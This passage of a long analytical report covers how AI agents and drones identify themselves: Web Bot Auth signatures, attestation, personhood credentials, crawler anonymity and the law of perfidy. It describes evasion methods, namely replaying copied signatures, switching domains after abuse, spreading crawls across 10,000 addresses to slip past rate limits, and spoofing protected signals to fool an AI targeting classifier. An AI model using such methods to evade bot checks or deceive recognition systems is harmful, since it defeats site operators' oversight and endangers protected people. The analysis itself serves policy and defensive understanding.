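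A signature also doesn't prove that an AI sent the request. A simple script written in 2005 could be adapted to sign requests, and a person typing commands by hand could sign them too. The purpose of a visit is just as hard to check. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a "card" on which an operator can give its contact details, the kind of content it is looking for, whether a user prompted the visit, and what it will do with the data. But an operator can sign a statement that it is indexing pages for search and then use them to train a model.

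Most web requests have no signature. Meunier and Major write that a server learns "nothing about the sender" from a missing signature, not even whether the sender is a human or a bot. Signing is voluntary under the draft. As with the optional lamps on self-driving cars, a missing signal would be more informative if every honest bot had to signal.

### Stolen keys, copied signatures and throwaway domains

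Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything in the organisation's name. The organisation can remove the key from its directory and publish a new one, but it cannot alert every website that has saved a copy. The draft's sample directory lets websites keep a copy for a day. If the organisation removes the key at noon, a server that last fetched the directory at 11:59 may accept the thief's signatures until 11:59 the next morning.

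Copying a signed request is easier than stealing the key, and the damage depends on what the agent signed. In the port example, someone who copied the request could repeat it until 12:05, but only to fetch the berths page. The draft also permits a signature that covers just the website's name and the Signature-Agent line. Anyone who obtained such a request, perhaps from a badly protected log, could use the signature on any page of the site until it expired. They could even submit a form with it, since the signature doesn't cover the message's contents. The draft recommends a maximum life of 24 hours, which is a long time for a copied signature to remain usable.

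For better protection, the server can require the agent to sign a number that works only once, as encrypted military identification systems do with a fresh challenge. The server then has to store the numbers it has already accepted. The draft lets each website decide whether to require this, presumably because a recipe site needs less protection than a bank.

The hardest problem is an operator who signs honestly under one domain, misbehaves, and then buys another. Meunier and Major acknowledge that the protocol doesn't prevent this, and write that it "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". Being able to switch domains keeps L, the loss that follows detection in the first section's formula, very small. If a new domain costs $10 and the operator loses nothing else, L is $10. Any abuse worth more than $10 is then profitable, even if websites catch every abuse.

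Reputation can raise L. Suppose websites restrict an unfamiliar domain for its first 60 days, and the restrictions cost an operator $200 a day in lost business. Replacing a detected domain now costs $12,010. If websites detect half of all abuse, an operator profits only from abuse worth more than about $6,000. An honest operator waits out the restrictions once, but an abuser has to do so again after each detection.

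An abuser could get around this by registering a hundred domains at once, for $10 each, and letting them age. To prevent this, websites would have to judge a domain by its record of good conduct instead of its age, since building a hundred good records takes work. The waiting period is also expensive for honest newcomers. A student with a new research crawler loses the same $12,000 worth of access as a fraudster on a first attempt, which may be enough to end the project.

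A bond could deter abuse at a lower cost to honest operators. Suppose each operator deposits $12,000 with a third party, which keeps the money if the operator breaks agreed rules. With the same 50 per cent chance of detection, an abuser would lose $6,000 on average. An honest operator gets the deposit back and loses only the interest, about $600 a year at 5 per cent. However, someone has to decide who broke the rules, and a website that dislikes bots would have a reason to make false accusations. If false accusations cost an honest operator its bond once every twenty years on average, its yearly cost doubles to $1,200.

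The main Web Bot Auth draft gives websites a stable name to which they can attach a record, but leaves the record-keeping to them. Neither of the Web Bot Auth drafts sets up a bond or a system for scoring reputation. A record should be enough to deter abuse by a search engine that wants to keep its access for years, but it will do much less to deter someone who needs access only once.

### Proving which software is running

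A Web Bot Auth signature identifies the holder of a key but not the program that used it. Remote attestation is meant to prove which software is running on a distant machine. It relies on a chip containing a private key that ordinary programs cannot read. As the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. To check the machine, a verifier sends it a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number together with the fingerprint. The verifier confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip, then compares the fingerprint with that of a known program.

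Proof of which software a boat is running could help support a claim about its autonomy. If inspectors had found that a boat's steering program could not open fire without human approval, a rival navy could ask for proof that the boat was running that version. Changing even one character of the program would change its digital fingerprint.

Businesses already use weaker versions. Booth and colleagues include SPIFFE and SPIRE, a standard and a tool for giving programs cryptographic identities, among the options for AI agents. SPIRE can check facts about a program and its machine before issuing credentials. NIST notes that many people expect cloud services to secure agents better, partly because they can use this kind of hardware, but that people will also keep running agents on their own computers.

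Attestation proves less about an AI agent than about a simple steering program. A language model's fingerprint stays the same whether its user asks for a summary or for help with a scam. An operator could include its instructions to the model in the fingerprint, but anyone checking them would need to read them. The agent would also read web pages and messages that nobody had approved, so even with fixed instructions, the checker would have to predict how the model would respond to everything it read.

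The proof also covers only the attested computer. A second computer might steer the boat while the approved one only answers challenges. In principle, the approved computer could even be on shore, with the boat relaying the captain's challenges to it by radio. Preventing this would require a protected connection from the chip to the rudder and weapons, and even that would not stop the crew from loading explosives by hand.

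In wartime the enemy would possess the chip, and researchers with physical access to computers have extracted secret keys from commercial security chips. A navy would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be based in a hostile country. Attestation is more convincing between a company and its cloud provider than between two navies, because the company and the provider both have contracts and reputations to protect.

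### Proving that you are a person

Personhood credentials reverse the approach by having people prove that they are people, so machines don't have to identify themselves. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential. The person's phone can later prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. In some designs, the phone also produces a different pseudonym for each website, so a site can detect when someone opens a second account, but two sites cannot use the pseudonyms to link accounts belonging to the same person.

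Credentials that prove a user is human are appealing because they don't depend on a dishonest machine's cooperation. A bot has no reason to announce itself to a website that blocks bots, but a person who wants to get in has a reason to show a credential. Chan points out that such a credential shows anonymously that someone is a unique human and does not identify AI systems, so it would not help a website work out which bot had caused trouble.

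Agent IDs and personhood proofs could work together. Many websites use CAPTCHAs, tests meant to be easy for humans and hard for software, but AI systems have become better at passing them. Chan suggests that a visitor who fails such a test could show an agent ID or accept restricted service, and that personhood proofs could eventually provide a stronger test. Visitors with neither an agent ID nor a personhood proof would then stand out, though some would be people who had lost their phone or could not get a credential.

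A personhood credential proves that a person obtained it but not that a person is using it now. The holder can give it to an agent as easily as a password, or rent it to a spammer. Limiting each person to one credential still makes large-scale deception more expensive. If people will rent theirs out for $5, a spammer who wants 10,000 fake accounts has to find 10,000 people and pay them $50,000. That could ruin a spam business, but it would be a minor expense for a government trying to influence an election, and someone who needs only one false identity would pay $5.

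### Who would control access?

Large network companies are helping to write these standards. Cloudflare carries traffic between a large share of websites and their visitors, and blocking unwanted bots is part of its business. Employees of Google and Amazon co-wrote the Web Bot Auth and registry drafts, and both companies run crawlers. Critics fear that such companies would decide which agents may use the web and perhaps charge them for it. A large search company could easily get approval, but a volunteer archiving local news might have to apply to a company that has never heard of the project, with little recourse if it refused.

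Supporters can reply that the protocol does not require anyone's approval. The volunteer can generate a key, publish it on any domain and start signing the same day. A website can check the signature itself or let a network company do it. Guerreiro and colleagues would let anyone publish a list of known agents, even on an ordinary file server or the code-sharing site GitHub. A group of libraries could therefore maintain a list of archiving projects its members trust. Meunier and Major write that the protocol gives websites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently.

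Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that issues website certificates automatically and for free, offers some precedent. Websites once had to pay for most of the certificates needed for encrypted connections, which could have kept small publishers out as encryption became standard in browsers. Chan suggests a similar service that would issue IDs to people who run their own agents.

The comparison with Let's Encrypt is limited because Let's Encrypt only has to confirm that an applicant controls a domain, which software can do in seconds, while deciding whether to admit a crawler requires judging its conduct. The main draft does not define how an agent earns trust or how one website could warn another about a badly behaved agent. A company that handles traffic for millions of websites can see how an agent behaves across all of them, while a small site sees only the agent's few visits there. Many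 small sites will reasonably prefer the company's judgement to their own.

So the reply answers the charge that the standard itself creates a gatekeeper, but a company could still become one through its data and default settings. If Cloudflare by default blocked signed agents it did not recognize, the volunteer's valid signature would be of little use on sites that kept the default. Shared public records of agents' conduct would weaken such a company's advantage, as would a rule requiring network companies to explain refusals and hear appeals. Both measures would need money and staff, and operators would have a reason to plant false praise for themselves and false complaints about competitors in the records.

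## The case for relying on observation, and for staying silent

A captain who watches a boat on radar doesn't have to trust its registry, its key or the company that vouches for it. Some analysts conclude that rivals should base their rules on what each can check for itself. Civil-liberties groups defend silence because identifying itself can leave an honest sender worse off. The first argument supports the second, since a receiver who judges machines by their conduct has less need to make anyone identify themselves.

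### What a rival can check

In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Thomas Shugart, a former US Navy submarine officer, looked for safety rules that the United States and China might both accept. He sorted the features of uncrewed ships and aircraft by whether a rival could verify them. He argues that when two states distrust each other, a rule about something neither can verify will lead each to suspect the other of cheating, even if neither is.

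Shugart lists position, speed, everyday conduct, lights and markings as verifiable, along with the presence and type of weapons on some craft. He also includes broadcasts, because a navy can compare them with its own sensors. If a boat's AIS message puts it ten miles north of the only echo on a captain's radar, she knows something is wrong with the message.

Shugart argues, however, that a rival can't readily tell by observation whether a craft is autonomous or remotely controlled, or what it would do in an emergency, such as whether it would fire on a ship that came too close. It is also hard to tell which state owns a craft, since several states may have bought the same model, or whether a company is running it on a state's behalf. His example is the Saildrone boats that a contractor operated for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf.

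The captain in the strait therefore can't confirm by observation the kind of boat she is facing or its operator. The autonomy light that Horowitz and Scharre suggested wouldn't let her confirm either one, because she could verify only that the light was on.

Shugart explains that autonomy is "mostly a function of software", so a weapon that picks its own targets can look just like one with a remote pilot. A navy could turn one into the other overnight with an update that no satellite would detect.

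### Could behaviour reveal autonomy?

One test is for the captain to jam every radio link to the boat. According to the Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, fully autonomous weapons are designed to complete missions where communications are impossible. If the boat still steers around a fishing vessel and follows her ship, it is probably steering itself.

The result is less clear if the boat keeps going straight, because many remotely piloted craft have a preset plan for a lost link. Suppose the captain thinks the boat is as likely to be autonomous as piloted, and expects 90 per cent of autonomous boats and 30 per cent of piloted ones to hold their course under jamming. If this one does, the chance that it is autonomous rises from 50 to 75 per cent. But if the enemy learns of the test and programs all its piloted boats to hold course, the same result lowers the chance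 slightly, from 50 to 47 per cent. An autonomous boat could as easily be programmed to stop when it loses contact, to pass for a piloted one.

Reaction time is similarly weak evidence of whether a boat is remotely piloted. A boat that swerves faster than a signal could travel to a distant pilot and back must have swerved automatically, but a piloted boat may also have automatic collision avoidance. Behaviour shows what one function did on one occasion, so it is an index, in Jervis's sense, of where the boat went, but a poor index of who or what chose its course.

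The captain may do better with a rule that doesn't depend on the answer. She could order the boat to turn away, and prepare to fire if it comes within two nautical miles. At fifteen knots from eight miles out, the boat would take 24 minutes to reach that line and another eight to reach her. She would treat a human pilot and a computer alike. But the rule gives an attacker a way to prepare. A boat could behave perfectly up to the line, then accelerate to 40 knots and reach her in three minutes. A relief boat with a broken rudder might also cross the line and come under fire.

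### Agreements for ordinary times

Existing agreements leave gaps even for conduct that a rival can observe. Shugart (2024) points out in *Uncrewed but Confident* that a 2014 US-Chinese memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air appears to exclude uncrewed warships. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lasers at the other side's personnel, but it has no rule against blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its control link.

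Shugart recommends filling the gaps in stages. The United States would first announce, along with allies, that it will apply such rules to uncrewed craft. It would then seek small amendments with China, and later a fuller agreement. That agreement would set radio frequencies for contacting uncrewed craft, discourage interference with their sensors and control links, and keep nuclear weapons off them. It would therefore discourage captains from jamming a boat to test its autonomy.

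Some of his proposals go beyond his own list of what rivals can verify. He counts the presence of nuclear weapons among the things they can't readily check, yet the nuclear ban is the one measure he would not let either side suspend. He also wants a way to announce that a craft has "gone rogue" and no longer obeys its operators. This would help a navy that really had lost control and wanted others to keep clear, but a navy could also use it, like an autonomy marking, to excuse a deliberate ramming.

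Even the verifiable rules might be hard to negotiate. According to Shugart, China tends to see verification as favoring the stronger side, and to want trust established before inspections rather than through them. Participants in the wargame behind his report concluded that the United States should adopt the rules even if China refused or broke them, Breaking Defense reported.

Shugart warns that either side might set the rules aside in a full-blown crisis. A state that wants to show resolve can attack a drone without killing anyone, which gives both governments a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder between a protest and a war. Rules that protected drones too well would remove that option. He therefore expects the measures to be most useful in normal times, when they might prevent a crisis from starting.

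### How an honest declaration can hurt

In March 2023 a Russian fighter jet dumped fuel and flew in front of an American drone over the Black Sea, then collided with it, causing it to crash. Shugart notes that the harassment would have violated the two countries' Incidents at Sea agreement if the drone had been carrying a crew. If the owner of a boat that looks the same with or without people aboard admits that it is empty, an opponent learns that sinking it will kill nobody and may break no agreement, so the owner would prefer to leave the opponent unsure. But attacking the boat is a half-rung on the escalation ladder only if the attacker knows that nobody is aboard, so a declaration that endangers the boat might make war less likely.

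Declarations can also help an opponent study a machine. A note in the CNAS report describes "stimulative intelligence", which means provoking an uncrewed craft to see how it reacts. An autonomous craft's reaction reveals something about its programming, while a remotely piloted craft's reaction reveals training and doctrine. With a truthful marking, the opponent would know which of these it was learning about. Suppose an autonomous boat turns away whenever another vessel comes within 250 metres. A rival that discovers this from one boat can herd every boat running the same software. The owner can vary the response or keep a separate program for wartime, but then honest neighbours also learn less from the boats' peacetime behaviour.

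On the web, the usual penalty for self-identification is being blocked. In July 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, defended crawlers that don't disclose who runs them. It argued that sites can and do block researchers, journalists and activists who criticize them. Facebook, for example, shut down the accounts of researchers who had used automated tools to study misinformation there, and demanded that they withdraw published work.

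EFF's best example is an investigation by the news site The Markup into whether Amazon favoured its own brands in search results. The Markup's crawlers posed as Firefox browsers so that they would receive the same pages as an ordinary shopper. Amazon might have treated them differently if they had identified themselves as crawlers or given no name at all. EFF calls this anonymous crawling, but the crawlers falsely identified themselves rather than staying silent. A law that protected silence but punished every false declaration would therefore still have applied to The Markup.

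Identification also makes it easier for sites to charge bots for access. *Two governments, one message*, a post by TollBit, which sells paywalls for bots, presents this as a benefit. Once bots have to identify themselves, a site can admit the ones it wants, block others and bill the rest. EFF objects to Web Bot Auth because it could enable this kind of charging, and archivists and start-ups may be unable to afford a licence.

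### Bot labels and anonymity

In 2018, California legislators proposed a bill that would have required any bot communicating with people online to disclose that it wasn't human. Such a label names nobody, but EFF (2018) still urged the bill's sponsor to withdraw it. EFF argued that bots often carry people's speech, and that the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to dictate what people say. Some artists also need the audience to be unsure whether a person or a program is speaking, and a label would ruin their work.

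EFF objects that enforcement can expose anonymous speakers. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) gives the example of a Twitter account that keeps posting eccentric criticism of a local politician. The politician suspects a bot and complains to a prosecutor, who has to find out who is behind the account. If it belongs to a person, she has to come forward and prove it, which reveals her identity to the official she was criticizing, although she has broken no law. EFF quotes the Supreme Court's description of anonymous speech as an "honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent".

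The original bill would also have made platforms investigate each report of a suspected bot and decide within 72 hours whether to label or remove it. Platforms can look for clues in internet addresses, mouse movements and the timing of keystrokes. But EFF warned that determined bot operators can defeat these checks, while people who dictate their posts or use privacy tools may fail them. Some accounts, called "centaurs", are run by a human and a machine together, so they don't fit the category of bot or human.

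Even a good test would mislabel many people. If 5 million of a platform's 100 million accounts are bots, a test that is right 95 per cent of the time for both bots and humans would flag 4.75 million bots and 4.75 million people. Those people, half of all those flagged, would then have to prove that they were human or accept the label.

The label could also do harm once attached. Lamo and Calo argue that it would make all bot speech sortable, so a platform, or a foreign government that bots have criticized, could block the whole category without having to identify the bots itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* adds that many social networks ban bots, so a law requiring bots to label themselves could in effect force them off those networks.

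Technology may have weakened the anonymity objection. Lamo and Calo wrote that nobody could verify that a speaker was a person without learning which person, but personhood credentials are designed to prove the first without revealing the second. A prosecutor might still reject a credential as proof, because its holder could have lent it to a bot. In 2019 an accused person could show that she was human by holding a lively conversation. That defence has since failed because bots have improved, as Lamo and Calo expected.

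None of these critics rejects every label. EFF proposed that legislators ask, "Why does it matter that a bot (instead of a human) is speaking?" One good answer is that a single campaign can use thousands of automated accounts to make a candidate look popular. California narrowed its bill to cover only bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote, and dropped the 72-hour procedure. EFF called the result "a crucial victory". The Knight essay also approved, but conceded that the law probably wouldn't stop foreign operators who don't care whether they break it.

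The free-speech objection is still strong. FIRE, a free-speech group, cites a federal court's decision to strike down California's law on election deepfakes, including its disclosure rules. In November 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, vetoed a bill that would have made AI services warn users about possible errors. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she gave free speech as one reason. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill, so the free-speech argument is useful to very large companies as well as to the lone dissidents it protects.

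### The costs of watching and of silence

The captain can spend half an hour on one boat, but a news site has a fraction of a second for each request, and more than half of all web traffic now comes from bots, according to Cloudflare data in Digiday's *WTF is a stealth crawler?*. EFF replies that the real problem is overaggressive crawling, which sites can limit without asking who is responsible. That is sound advice against a clumsy crawler, but a company can avoid such limits by spreading its requests over many internet addresses. If a site allows each address 60 pages an hour, a crawler using 10,000 rented addresses can request 50 pages from each and take half a million pages an hour without breaking the limit. The site could cap its total traffic, but that would slow down human readers too. No amount of watching would show whether the company was using the pages to train a model.

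A 2026 New York bill on "stealth crawlers" would require much more than a bot label. Crawlers of news sites would have to disclose who runs them and what the operators might do with the material. The Internet Archive (2026), which preserves old web pages, joined EFF in asking Hochul to veto the bill. Aggressive bots burden the Archive's own servers, but it objected that publishers could get a court order to unmask a crawler without first showing any evidence of wrongdoing. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), defines a stealth bot as one that interacts with a site without first disclosing its identity and purpose. Under this definition, even a well-behaved bot is a stealth bot if it discloses nothing.

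Silence can become suspicious even when no law requires identification. Suppose there are 1,000 crawlers, of which 800 are considerate and 200 are abusive, and 190 of the abusive ones are silent. If half the considerate crawlers are silent too, about 68 per cent of silent crawlers are considerate, and a site that blocks all silent crawlers mostly blocks considerate ones. If all but 20 of the considerate crawlers identify themselves, the figure falls to under 10 per cent and blocking looks reasonable. Each honest operator that identifies its crawler therefore makes silence riskier for those that still have a good reason for it. The same problem affects a ship that switches off AIS to hide from pirates, because sanctions evaders switch it off too. The problem also makes it harder to judge a company like Perplexity, which refused to identify its shopping agent to Amazon.

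An intermediary could let some honest crawler operators stay anonymous. For instance, an association of libraries might sign requests on behalf of its members, so that a site's operator would know that someone accountable had sent the crawler but not which library. This would suit an archivist, but it would not have helped The Markup, which needed Amazon to mistake its crawler for a customer.

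## Does the ban on perfidy make declarations credible?

A website that catches a disguised crawler can block it and perhaps sue its operator. In an armed conflict, some disguises are war crimes, so legal penalties might deter false declarations. But the law permits most deception in war, so the ban on perfidy makes a declaration more credible only if a false version of it would be illegal.

### The text of the ban

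The main treaty is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 37 defines perfidy as inviting an enemy to believe that the law of armed conflict entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, with intent to betray that belief. Examples include feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status, and using the emblems or uniforms of the United Nations or a neutral state to feign protected status.

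Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, divide the definition of perfidy into three elements, which are an identifiable act, an invitation to believe in legal protection, and an intention to betray that belief. All three can be present without a breach of Article 37, because it prohibits only killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. A platoon that fakes a surrender to get close to an empty warehouse and blow it up has not breached Article 37. Lawyers disagree about whether the prohibition covers failed attempts. Price (2020), in *Perfidy in Cyberspace*, notes that a commentary from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes them, while the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, an influential study of the law on cyber operations, were split.

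An older rule, in the Hague Regulations of 1907, forbids killing or wounding the enemy "treacherously" but doesn't define the word. It still applies alongside the Protocol, which the United States never ratified. According to *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from the NATO-linked cyber defence centre CCDCOE, the American military's law-of-war manual bans perfidy only when it is used to kill or wound, while the ICRC's study of customary law also includes capture. Like the manual, the statute of the International Criminal Court leaves out capture.

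Article 37 expressly allows ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Such ruses mislead an enemy about the facts without inviting him to rely on legal protection.

The Protocol is stricter about particular signs. Article 38 forbids improper use of the red cross and other protective emblems and signals, whether or not anyone is hurt. Article 39 forbids any use of neutral flags and uniforms in an armed conflict, and forbids using the enemy's during attacks or to help military operations. But these articles apply only to signs. In an example from Henderson and colleagues, a soldier who wears an ICRC armband to scout a prison camp breaks the law, but one who tells the guards he is from the ICRC technically does not. By the same logic, a boat breaks the law as soon as it falsely transmits a signal reserved for medical craft, but if it makes the same claim in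 plain English, it probably breaks the law only when the lie leads to a death, an injury or, under the Protocol, a capture.

### Why the law protects some signals and not others

Price, a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, gives two purposes for the ban. It preserves enough trust for a war to end before one side has annihilated the other, since nobody accepts a surrender that is likely to be a trap. It also assures soldiers who spare civilians and the wounded that the enemy may not lawfully exploit their restraint. After a few false surrenders, soldiers start shooting people who have their hands up, most of whom are really surrendering.

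The law doesn't protect passwords in this way. An army may use its enemy's codes and countersigns, although it generally may not fight in the enemy's uniform. Price explains that armies can be expected to guard their codes, but a flag or a red cross can't work if its owner hides it or keeps changing it. Stealing the coded reply of a navy's identification system is therefore a lawful ruse, which the navy is expected to guard against by changing its codes.

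Even for medical craft, the Protocol doesn't require an enemy to rely on the emblem alone. Under Article 23, a warship may order a medical craft to stop, move off or take a certain course. A clear refusal counts as an act harmful to the enemy, and the craft can lose its protection as a result. The owner may send the enemy the craft's name, description, sailing time, course and speed in advance. Medical aircraft need the enemy's agreement before they fly over areas it controls, and the enemy can order them to land for inspection.

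So if the boat in the strait identifies itself as a medical craft, the captain can order it to stop while it is still miles away. An uncrewed boat that really is a medical craft must be able to receive and obey that order. If its software can't do this, the boat will look like an attacker even if its cargo is harmless.

### Lies about being uncrewed or autonomous

In July 2026, three American drone boats struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas in Iran. *U.S. Employs Armed Surface Drones In Combat For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that this was the first confirmed U.S. use of such boats in combat. Navies therefore already have a practical interest in what a drone boat may be disguised as.

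The law of war almost certainly allows a military to pretend that a machine is autonomous. No rule protects a machine because it has no crew or because software steers it, so a false claim to either status doesn't invite an enemy to believe that the machine is legally protected, and counts as a ruse, like a dummy tank. The ban on perfidy would therefore not make the autonomy markings that Horowitz and Scharre suggested more credible in wartime. Nor would it do so in peacetime, because perfidy is an offence only in an armed conflict.

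The lie becomes more serious when the sender also claims a protected status. In the false message "uncrewed boat carrying medical supplies", the medical claim is the illegal part. A false distress call that implies people are aboard is also legally risky, because it invites others to believe there are shipwrecked people to rescue. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of naval law by a group of experts, treats an attack under feigned distress as perfidy. A false report that a boat has nobody aboard and has lost contact with its operators looks more like a ruse, since a runaway drone has no legal protection.

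Disguising an uncrewed machine as a civilian one is harder to classify. Henderson and colleagues point to the 2008 killing of the Hezbollah leader Imad Mughniyah in Damascus, reportedly by a bomb hidden in what looked like a civilian vehicle. Some lawyers called that perfidy. Others replied that disguising military equipment as a civilian object is different from a fighter posing as a civilian. An explosive drone built to look like a fishing boat would raise the same dispute, and an old exception for ships would complicate it further.

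### False flags and false transponders

An army on land may not use a neutral country's flag, but a warship at sea may, provided it takes that flag down and raises its own before opening fire. Yoga (2025), in *The Use of False Acoustic Signatures by Submarines*, attributes the difference to the lack of hiding places on open water. In both world wars, navies sent out armed "Q-ships" disguised as merchant vessels, which revealed themselves at close range after a submarine had surfaced. Article 39 of the Protocol does not change the custom on false flags at sea.

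The San Remo Manual prohibits warships from ever simulating certain vessels, including hospital ships, vessels on humanitarian missions, passenger ships carrying civilians, and vessels under the UN flag. Military aircraft have much less freedom than warships. Yoga writes that they have no recognized right to fly false flags or pose as civilian, even over the sea, so a bomber that kills people while transmitting an airliner's transponder code has probably committed perfidy.

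These rules don't clearly cover AIS. The Protocol's exception for naval warfare mentions flags, not radio broadcasts, although a merchant ship's AIS identity now serves much of the same purpose as a flag. Yoga asks whether a warship firing missiles from beyond the horizon must transmit its true identity first, since its target couldn't see its flag. If the warship only has to stop broadcasting a false identity, the target may see an unexplained radar echo and still not know whose it is. Neither treaty law nor state practice has settled the question.

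Here is how the rules would probably apply to an explosive boat in wartime, assuming that it counts as a warship:

| False signal | Probable legal position |
|---|---|
| "Nobody is aboard" or "software is steering" | Lawful ruse |
| A merchant ship's AIS identity, withdrawn before the attack | Probably lawful, by analogy with false flags |
| The same identity, kept up during the attack | Unlawful |
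| The identity of a hospital or relief vessel | Unlawful even before an attack, and perfidy if it leads to death or injury |
| A distress call implying people aboard | Perfidy if the sender exploits it to kill or injure |

The duty to reveal oneself made sense when gunners had to see their target. Suppose the boat approaches under a freighter's identity, switches to its own identity 500 metres away, and accelerates to 40 knots. The captain would have 24 seconds to react. The attacker may have obeyed the law, but the captain could not have relied on the identity the boat showed a minute earlier.

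Sound and lighting are no clearer as signals. A decoy drone can imitate a submarine's recognizable sound, and Yoga notes that a submarine that has changed its sound may be unable to change it back before firing a torpedo. Lee (2022) describes a dispute over warships' use of deceptive lighting, which one commentator considers illegal and another would judge case by case.

Most false AIS signals have nothing to do with killing an enemy. According to the American account in *One Ship and Three Identities* (Choudhury, 2026), the tanker Marinera switched off its AIS at least 17 times near Iran and later emerged under another name. A ship that does this to escape sanctions may break other rules, but it doesn't commit perfidy.

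### Do drones have to carry markings?

Customary law requires military aircraft fighting in an international armed conflict to carry an external mark of their nationality and military character. Henderson and colleagues think this applies to uncrewed aircraft too, but nobody on the ground could read a mark on the smallest ones. The American Wasp III has a wingspan of about 72 centimetres, and the Dutch Delfly Micro weighs three grams. Henderson and colleagues see signs that states may be moving towards an exemption for small unarmed drones.

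Land vehicles don't have to carry markings, but any they do carry must not be false. Henderson and colleagues would make an exception for robots with a roughly human shape. They think these should wear uniforms, because otherwise soldiers who feared such robots might start shooting at civilians.

At sea, the law depends on what counts as a warship. *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* (Imura) uses the definition in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires external marks of nationality, a commissioned commander and a crew under military discipline. A drone boat can carry the marks, but it is debatable whether an officer and operators on shore meet the other requirements. Defense One (2023) noted that the San Remo Manual offers little guidance because it was written without uncrewed warships in mind. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a drone controlled from a warship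 shares the warship's legal status, while one that counts as a separate vessel must meet the marking rules itself. A boat that isn't a warship may also lack a warship's privilege of flying a false flag.

A boat that met all these requirements would show that it belongs to a particular country's military. It could still leave the captain unsure whether anyone was aboard, since none of the rules requires a machine to reveal that it is uncrewed or autonomous.

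### Can anyone deceive a machine?

The definition of perfidy refers to an enemy's confidence and belief. In June 2026, three legal scholars, White, Kwik and Velenczei, tested this definition with an imagined attack in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, an essay published by the Lieber Institute at West Point. An AI surveillance system detects a convoy at dusk. The vehicles transmit recognized humanitarian codes, move like a medical evacuation, and have digital signatures that match a protected registry. The system classifies them as medical and a second system holds fire, without any human reading or believing the signal. The convoy, which carries no people, then releases drones that kill the defenders.

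Price argued in 2020 that perfidy requires deceiving a person. His main example is an attack on officials who have internet-connected pacemakers. The enemy sends malicious software disguised as an update from the manufacturer, the pacemakers install it automatically, and some officials die. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought a case like this would be perfidy. Price sides with the minority, who held that "confidence presupposes human involvement".

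Much of Price's case rests on the wording. An "adversary" in Article 37 is someone whom an attacker can kill, injure or capture, and a computer is an object. American law on military commissions and the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime both refer to the confidence or belief of "persons". A pacemaker that accepts a false update is only running its program. Price adds that hostile software nearly always hides among civilian code, since most of the internet is civilian. States would ignore a rule that outlawed this, because it would take away most of their cyber weapons.

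He admits that his reading has odd results. The attack is perfidy if the official has to press "accept" on a phone, but not if the pacemaker accepts the update by itself. It also isn't perfidy if the malware first switches the pacemaker to automatic updates, although the official dies in the same way each time.

White and colleagues would instead look at what the false signal made the system do. If the system withheld an attack because of the signal, as the law requires for a real medical convoy, they would say it relied on the signal, because it was standing in for people who would otherwise have made the decision. They limit their argument to a sender who fakes a protected cue, aims it at the enemy's recognition system, gets that system to hold back, and exploits the restraint to harm people. The humans who designed or operated the attacking machine must also have intended the betrayal.

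Henderson and colleagues did not decide the question in 2015. Their closest example is one in which someone alters an enemy's targeting database so that a headquarters appears as a hospital. They would call this perfidy only if the headquarters was directly involved in operations to kill, injure or capture the enemy. The false entry could mislead either software or an officer, and they attach no importance to the difference. They consider the deliberate creation of false confidence to be the essence of perfidy.

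Price's argument about the text is stronger. But his point about what computers do fits a pacemaker better than a targeting system. A pacemaker has no category for civilian status, whereas people gave the system watching the convoy a category for medical vehicles because the law protects those vehicles. A commander who lets the system decide has agreed in advance to trust certain signals. The Tallinn Manual already accepts that the person deceived and the person killed can be different people, so saying that the convoy deceived the commander goes only slightly further.

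The disagreement also matters less for signals that the law already reserves. If the convoy's codes are among the protective signals in Article 38, misusing them is illegal whether a person or a computer receives them. Price would extend that article to patterns that a computer reads as a red cross but a person doesn't notice. The hardest case is a burst of apparent noise that an enemy's classifier associates with ambulances. White and colleagues would still call it perfidy if someone designed it to have that effect. Proving that intent would probably require access to the attacker's system, and the attacker could say that its software had produced the signal without anyone intending it.

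### The compliance paradox

White and colleagues warn of a "compliance paradox", in which the more faithfully an army's machines honour protective signals, the more an enemy can gain by faking them. Soldiers are less predictable, since one may hesitate where another fires. Copies of the same program will all make the same mistake, so an enemy that finds a working fake can use it against every copy until someone changes the software.

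Suppose that 1,000 convoys transmit the medical signal and 10 of them are fake. Each fake that gets through kills 20 soldiers, and firing on a real convoy kills six patients and medics. If the army's system honours every signal, 200 soldiers die. If it ignores the signals and fires on every convoy, it kills 5,940 patients and medics. If every life counts equally, ignoring the signal would save lives only if more than 23 per cent of the convoys were fake. But an army that valued each of its own soldiers ten times as highly would have reason to ignore the signal once about 3 per cent were fake. A fairly small number of fakes could therefore lead it to loosen its system's restraints, and patients in real convoys would die as a result.

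Price anticipated that armies might respond to such tricks by lowering their machines' standards, and he would change the rules on emblems to address this. White and colleagues argue that the existing ban on perfidy has to cover machines, or armies will have an incentive to disregard protective signals. Either approach could reduce the number of fakes, but neither helps a system recognize one. Digital emblems, covered in a later section, are meant to do that.

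### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

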